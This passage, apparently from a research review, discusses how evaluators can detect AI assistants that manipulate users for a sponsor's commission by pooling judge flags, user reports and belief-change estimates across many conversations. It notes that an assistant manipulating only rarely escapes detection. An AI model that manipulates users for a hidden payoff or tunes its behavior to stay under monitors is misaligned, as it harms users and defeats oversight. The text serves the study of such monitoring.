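Jones and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can judge an adviser from a series of messages. Their students failed without feedback, which suggests that a series of messages is of little use to someone who never learns the true states. But five conversations are very few, and the students were trying to answer physics questions, not to audit the adviser. Srivastav and colleagues leave auditing across many interactions to future work.

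Pooling a judge's flags across many replies could help identify misaligned assistants. If the judge that flags 90% of manipulative replies and 5% of honest ones read 200 replies from each of many assistants, an honest assistant would collect about 10 flags. An assistant that manipulates in a fifth of its replies would collect about 44, because the judge would flag 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22% of them. If the evaluator investigated every assistant with at least 25 flags, almost all such manipulators would reach that threshold, but fewer than one in 10,000 honest assistants would. Even if only 1% of assistants were misaligned in this way, they would make up about 99% of those investigated.

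Individual flags from this judge were right only 15% of the time when 1% of replies were manipulative. Grouping flags by sender helps so much because false alarms are spread across all the honest assistants, while correct flags are concentrated on a few assistants. The advantage shrinks if the misaligned assistant rarely manipulates. If it did so in one reply in 100, the judge would flag 5.85% of its replies, compared with 5% for an honest assistant, and the evaluator would need over 4,000 replies to detect the difference.

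The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge might make the same error repeatedly because it dislikes an assistant's style. If an honest assistant writes enthusiastically about everything, the judge might flag 20% of its replies, or 40 out of 200. More replies would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. The remedy is to measure the judge's false alarm rate on the same assistant when it has no commission to earn, rather than on honest assistants in general.

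Evaluators can also pool listeners' suspicions. In the e-book experiment, about 22% of people reported bias in the persuading chatbot and about 10% in the neutral one. If an evaluator initially thought the two kinds of chatbot equally likely, one report of bias would raise the probability of the persuading kind to only about 70%. Answers from around 50 shoppers would usually be enough to tell the two apart, provided the evaluator asked all of them instead of relying on unprompted complaints.

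The same goes for predicted changes of belief. The language models that Shen and colleagues tested were off by 14 to 17 points for individuals, but these errors largely cancelled out, so no model was off by more than 3 points when averaged over all the conversations. Such a model might therefore estimate an assistant's average effect on its users fairly well, as long as the effect is clearly larger than 3 points.

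Pooling conversations could help most with identifying the agent's payoff, which is hardly possible from a single conversation. A warm description of B and a lukewarm description of A in one conversation are consistent with honest advice. If hundreds of conversations with different shoppers show the same contrast, and it reverses when the commission moves from B to A, the commission becomes the natural explanation. The caveats and the extra 67 words in the e-book experiment are a pattern of this kind, which Salvi and colleagues could measure because they knew which books were sponsored in each conversation.

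An outsider with only the chatbots' transcripts would have had a harder time detecting the sponsorship, because the researchers drew a new set of sponsored books for each search. The chatbots might praise a book in one conversation and play it down in the next. A real sponsor pays for weeks or months, so the chatbots would keep favoring the same products.
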